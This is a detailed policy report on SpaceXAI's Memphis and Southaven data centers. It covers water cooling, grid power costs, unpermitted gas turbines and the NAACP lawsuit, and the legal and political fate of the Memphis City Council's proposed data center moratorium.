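Companies cool data centers by evaporating water because it saves electricity. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), testimony to Vermont legislators, quotes an industry view that water is "the most efficient means of cooling in many places." Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, which fans alone cannot do. On a hot day, a data center without evaporation may therefore have to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Evaporation's advantage is smaller in humid weather, such as Memphis summers, because water evaporates less readily.

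Higher water use at power plants can also offset some of the water savings. Horwitt and Raffensperger point out in *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects* (2026) that fossil-fuel plants use more cooling water when demand for electricity rises. In Memphis, that water could come from the same supply, because TVA's gas plant next to Colossus 1 uses MLGW water.

A ban on evaporative cooling would probably still save most of the water, even after counting the water used to generate the extra electricity that other cooling needs. Suppose the ban raised the electricity use of a 340-megawatt site by 5 percent, or 17 megawatts. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 0.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so generating the extra power would take about 82,000 gallons a day, a tenth of Colossus 1's daily use in March.

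Using more chillers instead of evaporating water draws less from the aquifer but takes more electricity. This is a bigger problem for the neighbors if the electricity comes from gas turbines, which would make their air dirtier. Data centers can mostly avoid this tradeoff by evaporating recycled water, although cleaning and pumping it also takes some power.

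## Rules on electricity, gas turbines and air permits

In the summer of 2026, SpaceXAI's Memphis data centers took roughly a quarter of their electricity from the public grid and nearly all the rest from the company's own gas turbines in Mississippi. A rule that discourages one source tends to encourage the other. Supporters of the pause wanted protection from both the higher bills that grid power can cause for other customers and the air pollution near the turbines.

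### How a large customer gets grid power

A company applies to MLGW for power, but MLGW's supplier, TVA, has to agree too. Hardiman reports in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* that the decision for Colossus 1 went to TVA's board.

Hardiman's *MLGW says it can’t reject serving xAI with electricity* reports that the utility has said it can't refuse to serve xAI. But MLGW can say how much power is available and when. Colossus 1 began computing in August 2024 and got its first 150 megawatts from the grid on May 1, 2025, when a new substation was ready, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). A second substation was to follow that fall. By May 2026 the site had 300 megawatts of grid power, Cleanview found.

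In August 2025, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, said the utility would give xAI only a small amount of power for Colossus 2 and that TVA might not provide much either, according to *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI* (Hardiman, 2025).

The company, now called SpaceXSI, says on its web page *Fact V. Fiction* that it has a contract with TVA and MLGW under which it disconnects completely when the grid is strained. Disconnecting protects other customers from shortages, but the site then has to run on batteries and turbines. The grid is often strained on hot afternoons, which is also when smog forms fastest.

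### How the costs could reach household bills

The most visible cost is connecting to the grid. SpaceXSI says it spent $35 million on one substation, committed $20 million to another and paid for upgrades to the transmission system. A Tennessee law now requires data centers of 50 megawatts or more to pay for such equipment, according to Gadget Review's *Tennessee Forces Big Data Centers to Fund Their Own Power Grid*. An amendment lets utilities share the cost with other customers when an upgrade benefits everyone. That exception could be large because almost any new line benefits some other customers.

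Power plants and long-distance lines are a bigger concern. Their cost could reach a household in Memphis like this:

1. Data centers increase the demand that TVA expects.
2. TVA builds plants and lines to meet it.
3. TVA recovers the cost through the wholesale rates it charges MLGW and other local utilities.
4. MLGW passes the increase on to its customers.

If a data center then closed early, the remaining customers would still be paying for the plants.

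On August 20, 2026, two days after the council's first vote on the pause, TVA's board met in Memphis and created a separate rate for data centers. Data centers would pay about 10 percent more on average than they had as manufacturing customers, Nashville Scene reported, and those using more than 5 megawatts would also pay a capacity commitment charge. The rate applies to existing and new data centers, and TVA planned to phase it in over three years starting October 1, according to Alabama Daily News' *TVA to raise data centers’ electricity rates*.

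TVA's chief financial officer, Tom Rice, said the rate would make data centers pay for the construction needed to serve them. That is the right aim, but outsiders can't tell whether 10 percent is enough. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy complained in *TVA's Data Center Rate* (2026) that the public had seen only one slide with seven bullet points, and that no board member asked a question before the unanimous vote.

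*Powering the Boom* (2026), a report by the Tennessee policy group ThinkTennessee, found that households had seen the largest increases in electricity costs while data centers grew. The timing doesn't prove that data centers caused the increases, since fuel and repairs also affect rates. SpaceXAI probably affects bills less than its size suggests, because its largest campus makes its own power. Pallone argued in July that any such savings come "at great cost" to the community's health.

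### Justin Pearson's power figures

Pearson's August estimate of 2 gigawatts for all four data centers included over 300 megawatts for Colossus 1, according to Word In Black. The Colossus 1 figure is right, since the site had about 340 megawatts by July 2025.

Pearson's 2-gigawatt figure is slightly high. Colossus 2 and Macrohardrr had an estimated 946 megawatts in June 2026. SpaceX said in its stock-market prospectus that the next phase would add more than 400 megawatts, Larkin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*. That phase is almost certainly Minihard. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.7 gigawatts. Pearson may have rounded up or allowed for later growth.

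His comparison with a million homes is sound. ThinkTennessee calculated that data centers in TVA's region use enough electricity for 661,000 homes. The total behind that figure must be about 9.15 million megawatt-hours a year (Nashville Scene left out the word "million"), which gives the average use of a home:

9,150,000 ÷ 661,000 ≈ 13.8 megawatt-hours a year

2,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours ÷ 13.8 ≈ 1.27 million homes

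Even 1.7 gigawatts would be enough for about 1.08 million homes, if the data centers ran at full power all year.

The grid could supply 300 of the roughly 1,290 megawatts in use by June, or 23 percent, so SpaceXAI wasn't taking a million homes' worth of power from it. If Minihard runs on turbines too, the grid's share will fall to about 18 percent.

### What an air permit requires

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. Most kinds of plant count as major if they can emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The company has to estimate its emissions, show that they won't push the local air past federal limits, and install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment before the state or local agency decides.

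SpaceXAI went through the permit process for a permanent power plant in Southaven. More than 300 people came to the state's hearing, and every speaker opposed the plant, according to Scientific American. On March 11, 2026, after about seven months, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The process gives neighbors a hearing and stricter pollution limits, but the board can still approve a plant they oppose.

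The company's temporary turbines started running without any of these steps. The Shelby County Health Department said the turbines at Colossus 1 were exempt but didn't make clear which exemption applied, according to Pallone. In January 2025, the company applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. That spring, flights by the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 turbines on the site, and the center threatened to sue.

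The department issued the permit on July 2, 2025. It required the best available controls by September 1 and expires on January 2, 2027, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The permit did not settle whether the earlier turbines had been legal.

Mississippi gave a clearer reason for its exemption. In a letter of July 29, 2025, its Department of Environmental Quality said turbines that stayed on trailers for no more than 12 months were "mobile sources" that needed no permit. This makes some sense for a generator that moves between construction sites, but much less for dozens of turbines supplying one customer from one property, because the company can replace each machine within a year while the plant keeps running.

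The number of turbines in Southaven grew quickly. The figures below come from Pallone, Scientific American and the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a July 30 agreement that lists every temporary turbine.

| Site | Date | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | June 12, 2024 | At least 16 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Spring 2025 | 35 |
| Southaven, Mississippi | August 29, 2025 | 18 |
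| Southaven, Mississippi | January 6, 2026 | 27 |
| Southaven, Mississippi | June 10, 2026 | 60 |
| Southaven, Mississippi | July 15, 2026 | 69 |

In August 2025 a consultant for the company told Mississippi that the company planned to have 16 machines. The 69 machines had a combined capacity of about 1,776 megawatts, more than five times the power of Colossus 1.

### The Clean Air Act lawsuit

On April 14, 2026, the civil rights group NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued the company and its subsidiary MZX Tech in federal court. The NAACP (2026) complained that 27 turbines had started running without an air permit between August and December 2025. The turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the usual threshold for a major source.

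In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines while the case went on. It argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds and measuring over 100 feet were not truly "mobile", according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). A rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized on January 15 supported the NAACP's argument. In it, the agency said it had always regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources.

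On June 15, the company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice asked in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* to join the case as a plaintiff and then end it.

The department argued that the Constitution leaves decisions about enforcing federal law to the executive branch, so the government can end a private suit that enforces such a law. It relied on *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about private suits over fraud against the government. The NAACP replied that *Polansky* concerned a different kind of suit under a very different law, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). The firm also noted that the EPA's January rule appeared to contradict the government's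 position.

The department's practical argument was about national security. It wrote that the NAACP was trying to shut off power for AI that "supports the Department of War's military operations," the Mississippi Free Press reported. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. This may be a reason to give the company time to replace the turbines, but it has little to do with whether the turbines needed permits.

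All of these questions were still open when the council first voted on the pause in August, but the court answered several of them in October. On October 19 it let the Justice Department join the case but not end it, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. On October 30 Judge Debra M. Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are constitutional, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

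The October 30 ruling rejected the company's main defense but did not decide penalties or order the turbines off. The NAACP wants up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum for one violation lasting a year would be about $45 million, slightly more than Anthropic pays SpaceXAI for computing in a day. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion.

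### The defense of the turbines

SpaceXAI defends its use of turbines by pointing out that the grid couldn't deliver enough power on the company's schedule. It says it used the temporary turbines at Colossus 1 while it was getting connected and has since removed all of them. It expects to keep only 12 of the 15 permitted turbines and eventually to use them only in emergencies. It says their controls will cut nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million, making the site the lowest-emitting facility of its type in the country.

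The company's best argument on Southaven is that it asked the regulator and followed the answer. Judge Brown agreed that Mississippi had "fairly notified" the company of its view, although she said that view did not bind the court. The company's reliance on the letter could still help it when the court considers penalties.

SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026) says monitoring shows that local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards," and that the company is investing in advanced emission controls for all its mobile turbines. In July, only 14 of the 69 turbines had the catalytic controls it describes, and the state's order lists water treatment as the control on the other 55.

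Mississippi officials defended their decision. In Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, a spokesperson for the state's environmental department said that the EPA's rule left permitting to the states and had not changed the turbines' status under Mississippi law. Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* reports that the state also argued that the lawsuit threatened its ability to regulate its own environment. Governor Tate Reeves warned that stopping the turbines could disrupt the state's economy. He has called the company's expansion of more than $20 billion the largest private investment in Mississippi's history.

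Southaven's mayor said in January that the project could bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million for the city, county and schools. William Jerome, an alderman, told Scientific American, "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." His view was a reasonable reading of what the state had told the company, but it became much harder to defend after October 30.

Officials wanted the plant for economic reasons, but those reasons don't justify running it without the controls that a permit requires. The exemption mainly saved the company time. The company got a permit for the permanent plant in about seven months, which is good evidence that it didn't need an exemption.

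### The removals that began in August

The July 30 order gave every temporary turbine a retirement date. The first was August 18, the day of the council's first vote. The schedule has three main stages:

| Retirement dates | Turbines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 18–28, 2026 | 11 | 290 megawatts |
| December 17–31, 2026 | 16 | About 286 megawatts |
| March 23–July 14, 2027 | 42 | 1,200 megawatts |

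Two-thirds of the capacity could therefore stay into 2027. The state also let 13 turbines run past their 12-month limit, some by five months, because the permanent plant was behind schedule. Those 13 have the best pollution controls in the fleet, so they were the least harmful to extend.

In return, the company agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines after July 15, 2026, test the emissions of the 14 cleanest, and report removals every two weeks. A turbine that breaks the conditions loses its exemption. But the order also declares that the company had not violated Mississippi's permitting rules. Environmental groups said the order would allow "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year, the Memphis Flyer reported.

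Gas use will continue after the temporary turbines are removed. The permanent plant would supply 1.2 gigawatts, less than the roughly 1.35 gigawatts that Colossus 2, Macrohardrr and Minihard seem to need together. Cleanview reports that the company has ordered five much larger turbines with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

### The rules supporters wanted

On September 1, Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer requested a joint ordinance that would regulate turbines. Philip Spinosa's framework that day included compliance with environmental standards and protection for ratepayers from infrastructure costs. Jeff Warren's framework included penalties and enforcement, the Memphis Flyer reported. Press accounts don't mention any limit on the number of turbines, their emissions or the costs a utility could pass on.

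| Rule | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|
| Limits on where gas turbines may stand | City council and county commission, through the development code |
| Pollution controls and limits at Colossus 1 | Shelby County Health Department |
| Independent air monitors in Memphis | City council, by paying for them |
| Air monitors at the company's expense | Shelby County Health Department, as a permit condition |
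| Payment for local lines and substations | MLGW, within state law |
| Wholesale rates for data centers | TVA |
| Permits and removal dates in Southaven | Mississippi, or a federal court |

The council's best option on turbines is to treat a data center's power plant as a separate land use that needs a special use permit. Neighbors would get a hearing before turbines arrived, even if an air regulator called the turbines temporary. The code could exempt emergency generators if it capped their operating hours.

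Such a rule would not cover the Southaven plant in Mississippi, where the city has no authority. But Colossus 2 and Minihard are in Memphis, so the city and county could require applicants for building permits to show that their electricity will come from the grid or from plants with full air permits. The company would probably object that Memphis was regulating Mississippi's power plants. Still, this is the only land-use rule on the list that could affect where a Memphis data center gets its power, and it would have been useful before Colossus 2 opened.

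Better air monitoring should be easier to agree on, because both sides make claims that nobody can fully check. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, installed three monitors at her house. Over four months, fine-particle levels exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time, but the monitors couldn't show how much came from the turbines. The area also had a smog problem before the plant arrived. Monitors upwind and downwind of a site would help distinguish the company's pollution from other sources. The $100,000 that Memphis planned for environmental monitoring could pay for some monitors around Colossus 1, but not in Southaven, where they are most needed.

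Memphis has less control over electricity bills. The council can press MLGW to publish its data center contracts and to require a deposit or minimum payment from data centers, so that other customers don't have to pay for a substation that a data center stops using. The council can't set TVA's wholesale rate or make TVA publish the calculations behind it. ThinkTennessee recommended in August that large data centers cut their use at peak times and pay for the lines that serve them. SpaceXAI says it already does both in Memphis, so a rule would mostly apply the same terms to the next company.

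A complete ban on turbines would be riskier for ratepayers. Moving the Southaven load to the grid would more than quadruple the 300 megawatts SpaceXAI takes from TVA, and TVA might have to burn more gas to supply it. TVA's plants would at least have permits, and the most efficient ones generate about 1.5 times as much electricity as portable turbines from the same amount of gas. The county has an earlier chance to tighten the rules at Colossus 1, where the company's permit expires on January 2, 2027. If the company applies for a new permit, the health department could limit the turbines to emergencies and require monitors at the fence.

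## Whether a pause would expose the city to lawsuits

A Memphis City Council committee took up the one-year pause on August 18, 2026. Council member Janika White asked whether the pause could expose the council and the city to lawsuits. She also asked about other "potential collateral consequences," Memphis Flyer reported.

A lawsuit can end a pause before any judge rules on it. Hill County, in rural Texas, adopted a pause of up to a year in the spring of 2026, and a developer sued for $100 million. Two weeks after adopting the pause, the county's commissioners voted unanimously to drop it, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). They replaced it with a checklist for developers, which the county's chief official, Shane Brassell, believed was on firmer legal ground. Memphis had a stronger position because Tennessee cities can zone land and pause development, while Texas counties have very little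 power over land use.

A developer suing Memphis would probably have claimed that the pause took its property without compensation, overrode a vested right, or singled it out.

### Taking property without compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. A limit on what owners may do with their land can also count as a taking if it is severe enough.

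The main precedent on temporary pauses is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, a 2002 US Supreme Court case. The agency had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land automatically entitled them to compensation. The court disagreed, 6–3, and told judges to consider instead how much the owner lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. The majority wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," but it set no maximum length.

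The August proposal set the length of the pause at exactly that one-year mark. The 18-month version that failed in October would have been somewhat harder to defend.

Most owners would not have lost much under a one-year pause. They could still have used their land for anything else the zoning allowed, such as a warehouse, and built a data center later. If investors discount future income by 10 percent a year, waiting one year costs them about 9 percent of a project's value:

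1 − (1 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.09

In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld zoning in Euclid, Ohio, that had reportedly cut the value of a company's land by 75 percent. A 9 percent loss would therefore probably not have been a taking.

A data center company could argue more strongly than the Lake Tahoe landowners that a pause upset its expectations. Those owners waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building a house, so a 32-month pause made little difference to most of them. A company like SpaceXAI buys a site to start computing within months. But a buyer can't reasonably expect land-use rules never to change, so this claim would most likely have failed too.

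### Vested rights

A claim based on Tennessee's vested-rights law would have posed a much greater risk to Memphis. The state has repeatedly moved up the date on which developers gain protection.

Tennessee courts used to require a building permit plus substantial construction or spending before a developer had a vested right to build under existing rules. The state's Court of Appeals applied that rule in 2012 and ruled against a developer that wanted to build the seventh phase of a project under old road standards, according to *Vested Property Rights* (2025), a summary from MTAS, a state advisory service for cities. The legislature replaced the rule with the Vested Property Rights Act of 2014, which took effect on January 1, 2015, according to the same summary.

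The act, as published in Tennessee Code's *Power of municipal planning commission to promulgate provisions for development* (2019), gives a developer a vested right when the local government approves a development plan or, if the project needs no plan, a building permit. The standards in effect on the approval date continue to apply to the project, and the city can't use zoning to stop or delay it.

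In 2023 the legislature declared that property owners should expect officials to judge a permit application by the law in effect when it was filed. The declaration, in Tennessee Code's *Legislative intent* (2026), also rejects the "pending ordinance doctrine," under which a city could hold an applicant to a zoning change it was still considering. A Knoxville rule (Knox Planning, 2025) protects a project starting on the day the developer submits its plan or permit application, or the day the city approves it, whichever is earlier. Knoxville wrote that rule to follow the 2014 act, which suggests the legislature has amended the act since 2019.

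| Rule | What the developer needs | Minihard | An application filed in September 2026, before a final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rule before 2015 | A permit, plus substantial work or spending | Protected | Not protected |
| 2014 act, as of 2019 | An approved plan or permit | Protected | Not protected until approved |
| 2023 declaration and Knoxville's rule | An application | Protected | Probably protected |

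All of these rules would have protected Minihard if the city had issued its building permit. The city had almost certainly done so by the time the roof was half built.

If Memphis had withheld a later permit that Minihard needed, such as one for a substation, SpaceXAI would probably have won in court. The 2014 act has only narrow exceptions. A city can enforce a new standard if it finds in writing that a project seriously threatens public health or safety and that the developer can't reduce the threat within a reasonable time. It can also end a vested right if the applicant knowingly misrepresented something important to get the permit. SpaceXAI did not tell the public what Minihard was for, but that doesn't meet this exception, and nobody seems to have accused the company of misleading the planning office.

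The ordinance would have been harder to defend against lawsuits from developers who applied during the nine weeks between the first reading and the deciding vote. State law probably protected their applications, but the ordinance would have made staff stop work on them.

The city could have replied that it was only postponing its decisions. The 2014 act accounts for moratoria by pausing a developer's vesting period while one is in force. But that provision seems meant to keep developers from losing time, and it doesn't clearly allow a city to halt a project that already has a vested right. Memphis would also have gained little from delaying applications if it later had to judge them under the old rules.

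The simplest fix would have been to let staff finish pending applications and refuse only new ones. The council may have done this in October, since Cardozo's headline called the shorter halt a pause on new applications.

### Singling out one company

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection of the laws. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a single property owner can sue under it. The owner must show that the government intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so. The lack of a rational basis is hard to prove because courts accept almost any plausible reason.

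In a lawsuit, SpaceXAI could have cited JB Smiley Jr.'s statement that Minihard had prompted the pause and Yolanda Cooper-Sutton's criticism of how Musk does business. But the ordinance applied to every new data center in Memphis. That breadth, though poor policy, would have helped the city's defense.

The company would also have had trouble showing that the pause harmed it, since its existing data centers and Minihard could have continued. Federal judge Samuel Mays dismissed a suit against Memphis for a similar reason in 2020. Elvis Presley Enterprises had accused the city of retaliation after the Land Use Control Board delayed a decision on expanding Graceland, but Mays found "no immediate injury," Insurance Journal (2020) reported. A company with a project ready to file would have had a better case than Graceland's owner did, because a citywide refusal to accept applications is more definite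 than one postponed decision.

### Allan Wade on how long a pause can last

The Memphis Flyer reported that council attorney Allan Wade told members on September 1, "You can't continue a moratorium indefinitely." He added that the city would no longer need the moratorium once it had rules for data centers.

Wade's point fits *Tahoe-Sierra*, in which the agency needed the time to finish a plan. A city's best defense of a pause is that it is using the time to write rules. If Memphis had finished in four months, it would have had little reason to keep refusing permits for another eight. The ordinance could have ended the pause automatically when the new rules took effect.

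The council also had to follow the right procedure. Nashville Mayor Freddie O'Connell wrote in *Executive Order 59*, dated June 15, 2026, that state law allows a moratorium only through an ordinance that the local planning commission has reviewed. Press accounts of the August votes in Memphis don't mention such a review. If the council had skipped it, a developer could have challenged the pause without proving any of the constitutional claims, though this would have been the easiest risk to remove.

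### DC BLOX and the Nashville Zoo

DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, planned a data center on about 23 acres next to the Nashville Zoo. More than 500,000 people signed a petition against it. Nashville's code had no category for data centers, so zoning administrator Joel Hargis first classified the project as an office. He reclassified it as a warehouse on July 17, 2026, after receiving floor plans, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). The zoning allowed both uses.

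On July 21 the Metro Council, which governs Nashville, unanimously paused data center permits until December 1. It also passed siting rules that ruled out a data center on land DC BLOX had recently bought near the zoo for $23 million. CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026) reported that the council voted 27–5 on August 5 to let the city take the land by eminent domain. Joy Styles, a council member who opposed that plan, had called it a "guaranteed lawsuit," according to Nashville Scene.

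Her prediction came true within a week, when DCB Nashville, a DC BLOX subsidiary, sued in federal court on August 11 over Nashville's pause. The company called the pause a "targeted attack" and argued that it had a vested right to build because the zoning allowed a data center when it applied. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the company also said the city had kept processing another data center's application while holding up the company's own. Nashville Scene reported that the company described a June phone call in which the city's legal director allegedly said Nashville would do whatever it could to stop the project.

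If those allegations are true, DC BLOX had better evidence of being singled out than SpaceXAI would have had in Memphis. Nashville had a particular project to stop and was trying to take the land under it. Nashville also passed its permanent rules on the same day as the pause, so by Wade's reasoning the pause served little purpose.

In early October, Judge Eli Richardson dismissed DC BLOX's suit and refused to block the city's measures while the case went on. He found that the company had been inconsistent about which property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, which means the company could try again. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reported that it had 21 days to restate some of its claims more clearly. By October 22 it was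 planning to amend its complaint, West Kentucky Star reported.

The dismissal was only mildly reassuring for Memphis because the court ruled that the company had described its property interest badly, and the next company might not make the same mistake.

The two sides then argued over vested rights before Nashville's Board of Zoning Appeals. On November 10, Hargis wrote to the board that the city could not apply its new rules to DC BLOX because state law required it to use the rules in effect when the company applied. Courtney Johnston, the area's council member, and the zoo both disputed this. Johnston said that by his reasoning, developers "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper," call it a site plan and claim a vested right.

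On December 3 the board ruled that DC BLOX's planned data center near the Nashville Zoo could not proceed under the old rules (Montesinos 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). Focal News reported that the board found the company had not established vested rights. DC BLOX can appeal to a court (Elliott, *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*).

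A court may overturn the board's decision on appeal. Johnston's objection makes sense when an applicant has filed only a rough sketch, but DC BLOX had submitted floor plans before the council acted, and the 2023 declaration strongly favors applicants. If a court sides with the company, Tennessee cities will have to assume that a pause can't stop anyone who has already filed a reasonably complete application.

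The federal case was also still pending. A judge was due to hear arguments on December 1, the day the pause expired. The hearing was probably about a revised complaint, though Focal News called it an appeal of the dismissal, which a different court would hear. The judge appears not to have ruled by December 4.

### What the legislature could do

Tennessee cities get their zoning authority from the state, so the legislature could take away Memphis's power to regulate data centers even if the city won every lawsuit. A bill from State Senator Heidi Campbell, which the Memphis Flyer described in August 2026, would instead guarantee local control over data centers. There seems to have been no further news of the bill by early December, and the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

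Campbell's bill is unlikely to pass because she is a Democrat in a legislature with a large Republican majority. The 2023 declaration is also a bad sign for Memphis, because in it legislators said that owners' interest in using their property outweighs a local government's need to work out the details of a zoning change. That reasoning is close to an argument against moratoria in general.

But resistance to data centers extends beyond Democratic cities. Warren and Coffee counties, which are largely rural and conservative, had also paused them by August, and their legislators may not want to overrule the counties. The legislature has also been willing to put some limits on the industry, such as making large data centers pay for their grid connections.

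A one-year pause that began in September 2026 would have covered the state legislature's whole 2027 session, giving legislators time to cancel it. Finishing the permanent rules sooner would not necessarily protect them, since a state law could override them too unless it exempted rules already in place. The legislature is a bigger risk to Memphis than a developer's lawsuit because a state ban on local rules would apply to every data center, while losing in court might cost the city some money or force it to accept one data center.

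## Whether new rules could replace the pause, and how the council voted

No member of the Memphis City Council voted against the one-year pause on August 18, 2026. Two members then outlined permanent rules for data centers, and the council had to decide whether it could write such rules without first stopping approvals. Nine weeks after the August vote, six members voted against a longer version of the pause, and the council settled for 135 days.

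| Date in 2026 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, committee | One-year pause | Passed |
| August 18, first reading | One-year pause | Passed 13–0 |
| September 1, second reading | One-year pause | Passed |
| October 6, third reading | Long pause | Postponed for the second time |
| October 20, third reading | Long pause, by then probably 18 months | Failed 6–6 |
| October 20 | 135-day halt | Passed 7–5 |

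### The unanimous first reading

The ordinance reached its first reading only hours after it came out of committee. Members added it to that afternoon's agenda, Hardiman reported, so they had little time to study it or hear from opponents.

The 13–0 vote is weaker evidence of support for the pause than it looks, because a first reading mostly keeps a proposal alive. A member with doubts can vote yes and still amend or oppose the measure later. Janika White asked about lawsuits in committee that day and then voted yes. Smiley had also made the vote partly about the council's standing, saying it "deserves to be treated with respect" by the people promoting data centers, according to the Memphis Flyer. Members could agree with that whatever they thought of pausing permits for a year.

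### Philip Spinosa's framework

Spinosa presented his framework to the council's Planning and Zoning committee on September 1. He compared the growth of data centers to the space race and said Memphis could take part in a "new deal." He argued that the city could allow data centers without having to accept a company's terms.

Memphis Flyer calls the framework "five-piece" but lists six subjects. The last two, local economic participation and permanent jobs, probably shared a heading.

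| Subject | What it would need to work as a rule |
|---|---|
| Compliance with environmental standards | A penalty the city controls, such as withholding a building permit until the company has its air permits |
| Protection of ratepayers from infrastructure costs | A deposit or minimum payment, set with MLGW |
| Aquifer and water security | A limit in gallons and a list of acceptable water sources |
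| Community and resident protection | Minimum distances and noise limits |
| Local economic participation | A definition of a local business and a required share of the work |
| Permanent jobs | A number of jobs, a deadline and a penalty for missing it |

The first subject, compliance with environmental law, adds the least by itself because companies already have to comply. SpaceXAI and its critics disagreed about what the law required for its turbines, and a city rule that companies obey the law would not have settled the disagreement.

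Spinosa presented the framework as unfinished. He said it was enough to "establish the principles, set clear expectations, and move forward thoughtfully," and he wanted the city, the county, TVA, MLGW and residents to work out solutions together. The partners are realistic, but negotiations among so many parties are slow, so the framework is a poor substitute for a pause unless the city can protect itself in the meantime.

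### Jeff Warren's rules

Warren's framework called for public disclosure, penalties and enforcement for future expansions, along with a ban on some kinds of water-intensive cooling. He thought residents mainly objected to data centers arriving when the city couldn't say how they used its resources. He still wanted some data centers to come, saying, "We don't want to be a data center desert."

His attention to expansions was useful because the moratorium's wording left some doubt about whether it covered new buildings on an existing campus. The disclosure rule would be the quickest of his rules to write, because it needs little more than a list of what companies must report.

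Large penalties are harder to impose because Tennessee's constitution requires a jury for any fine above $50. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court applied that limit to punitive fines under city ordinances. At $50 a day, a violation would cost a company $18,250 a year, about what Anthropic pays SpaceXAI every 40 seconds to use Colossus 1.

Memphis would have to enforce its rules mainly through permits. It could refuse the next building permit to a company that had broken the rules, or attach conditions to a special use permit and revoke it if the company ignored them. Both methods work best on companies that still want to build. They would put much less pressure on a company that had finished its campus and held its land by right.

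### Whether an outline could take the place of a pause

Council attorney Allan Wade treated the moratorium and the frameworks as compatible. He told the committee that the moratorium would give the city time to develop a framework like Spinosa's. Already having an outline would "move the ball down the road faster than a year," he said, and the city could drop the pause once the rules were in force.

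That order matters because an outline doesn't bind anyone. Until the new rules became law, a company could still apply under the old ones and probably stay under them. Three council readings take at least four weeks, and a change to the development code also needs a Land Use Control Board hearing and the County Commission's approval. Even with a finished text, the city would probably need two or three months to pass the rules, almost as long as SpaceXAI took to get Colossus 1 running.

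A pause also gives companies that dislike the proposed rules a reason to want them finished. Without one, they gain from every postponed meeting because they can keep filing under the old code.

The council and the commission could have replaced the pause with a short amendment requiring a special use permit for any large data center, then added the details on water, noise and distance later. Nashville's council passed its siting limits on the same day as its pause, so a narrow rule doesn't need a year of drafting. The frameworks Spinosa and Warren outlined didn't take this approach, and were broader and less ready.

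### Objections from supporters of the pause

Community organizer Amber Sherman called the September 1 committee meeting a "mess" and complained that residents had asked for a moratorium but got Spinosa's framework. Her complaint was fair if Spinosa meant the framework to replace the pause. But some supporters of the pause had also asked for rules. Protect Our Aquifer had proposed minimum standards two weeks earlier, and its director, Sarah Houston, wanted the pause so that the city could "get these guardrails right." Writing a framework like Spinosa's was close to what she wanted the city to do during the pause.

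Yolanda Cooper-Sutton had a different complaint. She said the council had kept her and County Commissioner Erika Sugarmon from pursuing the framework. Memphis Flyer gives only her side and no reason for the refusal. There may have been a procedural reason, but blocking the draft looks like a mistake, because it was the only one known to have the support of both a council member and a county commissioner.

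Hardiman reported procedural attempts to delay Spinosa's and Warren's frameworks, which suggest that some council members already opposed this middle ground. Johnson (2026) reported in *Council Hears Data Center Guideline Proposals as Moratorium Passes Second Reading* that the moratorium itself passed its second reading.

### The meeting of October 6

The third reading was probably due around September 15, since the council usually meets on the first and third Tuesdays. The council postponed it, then postponed it again on October 6.

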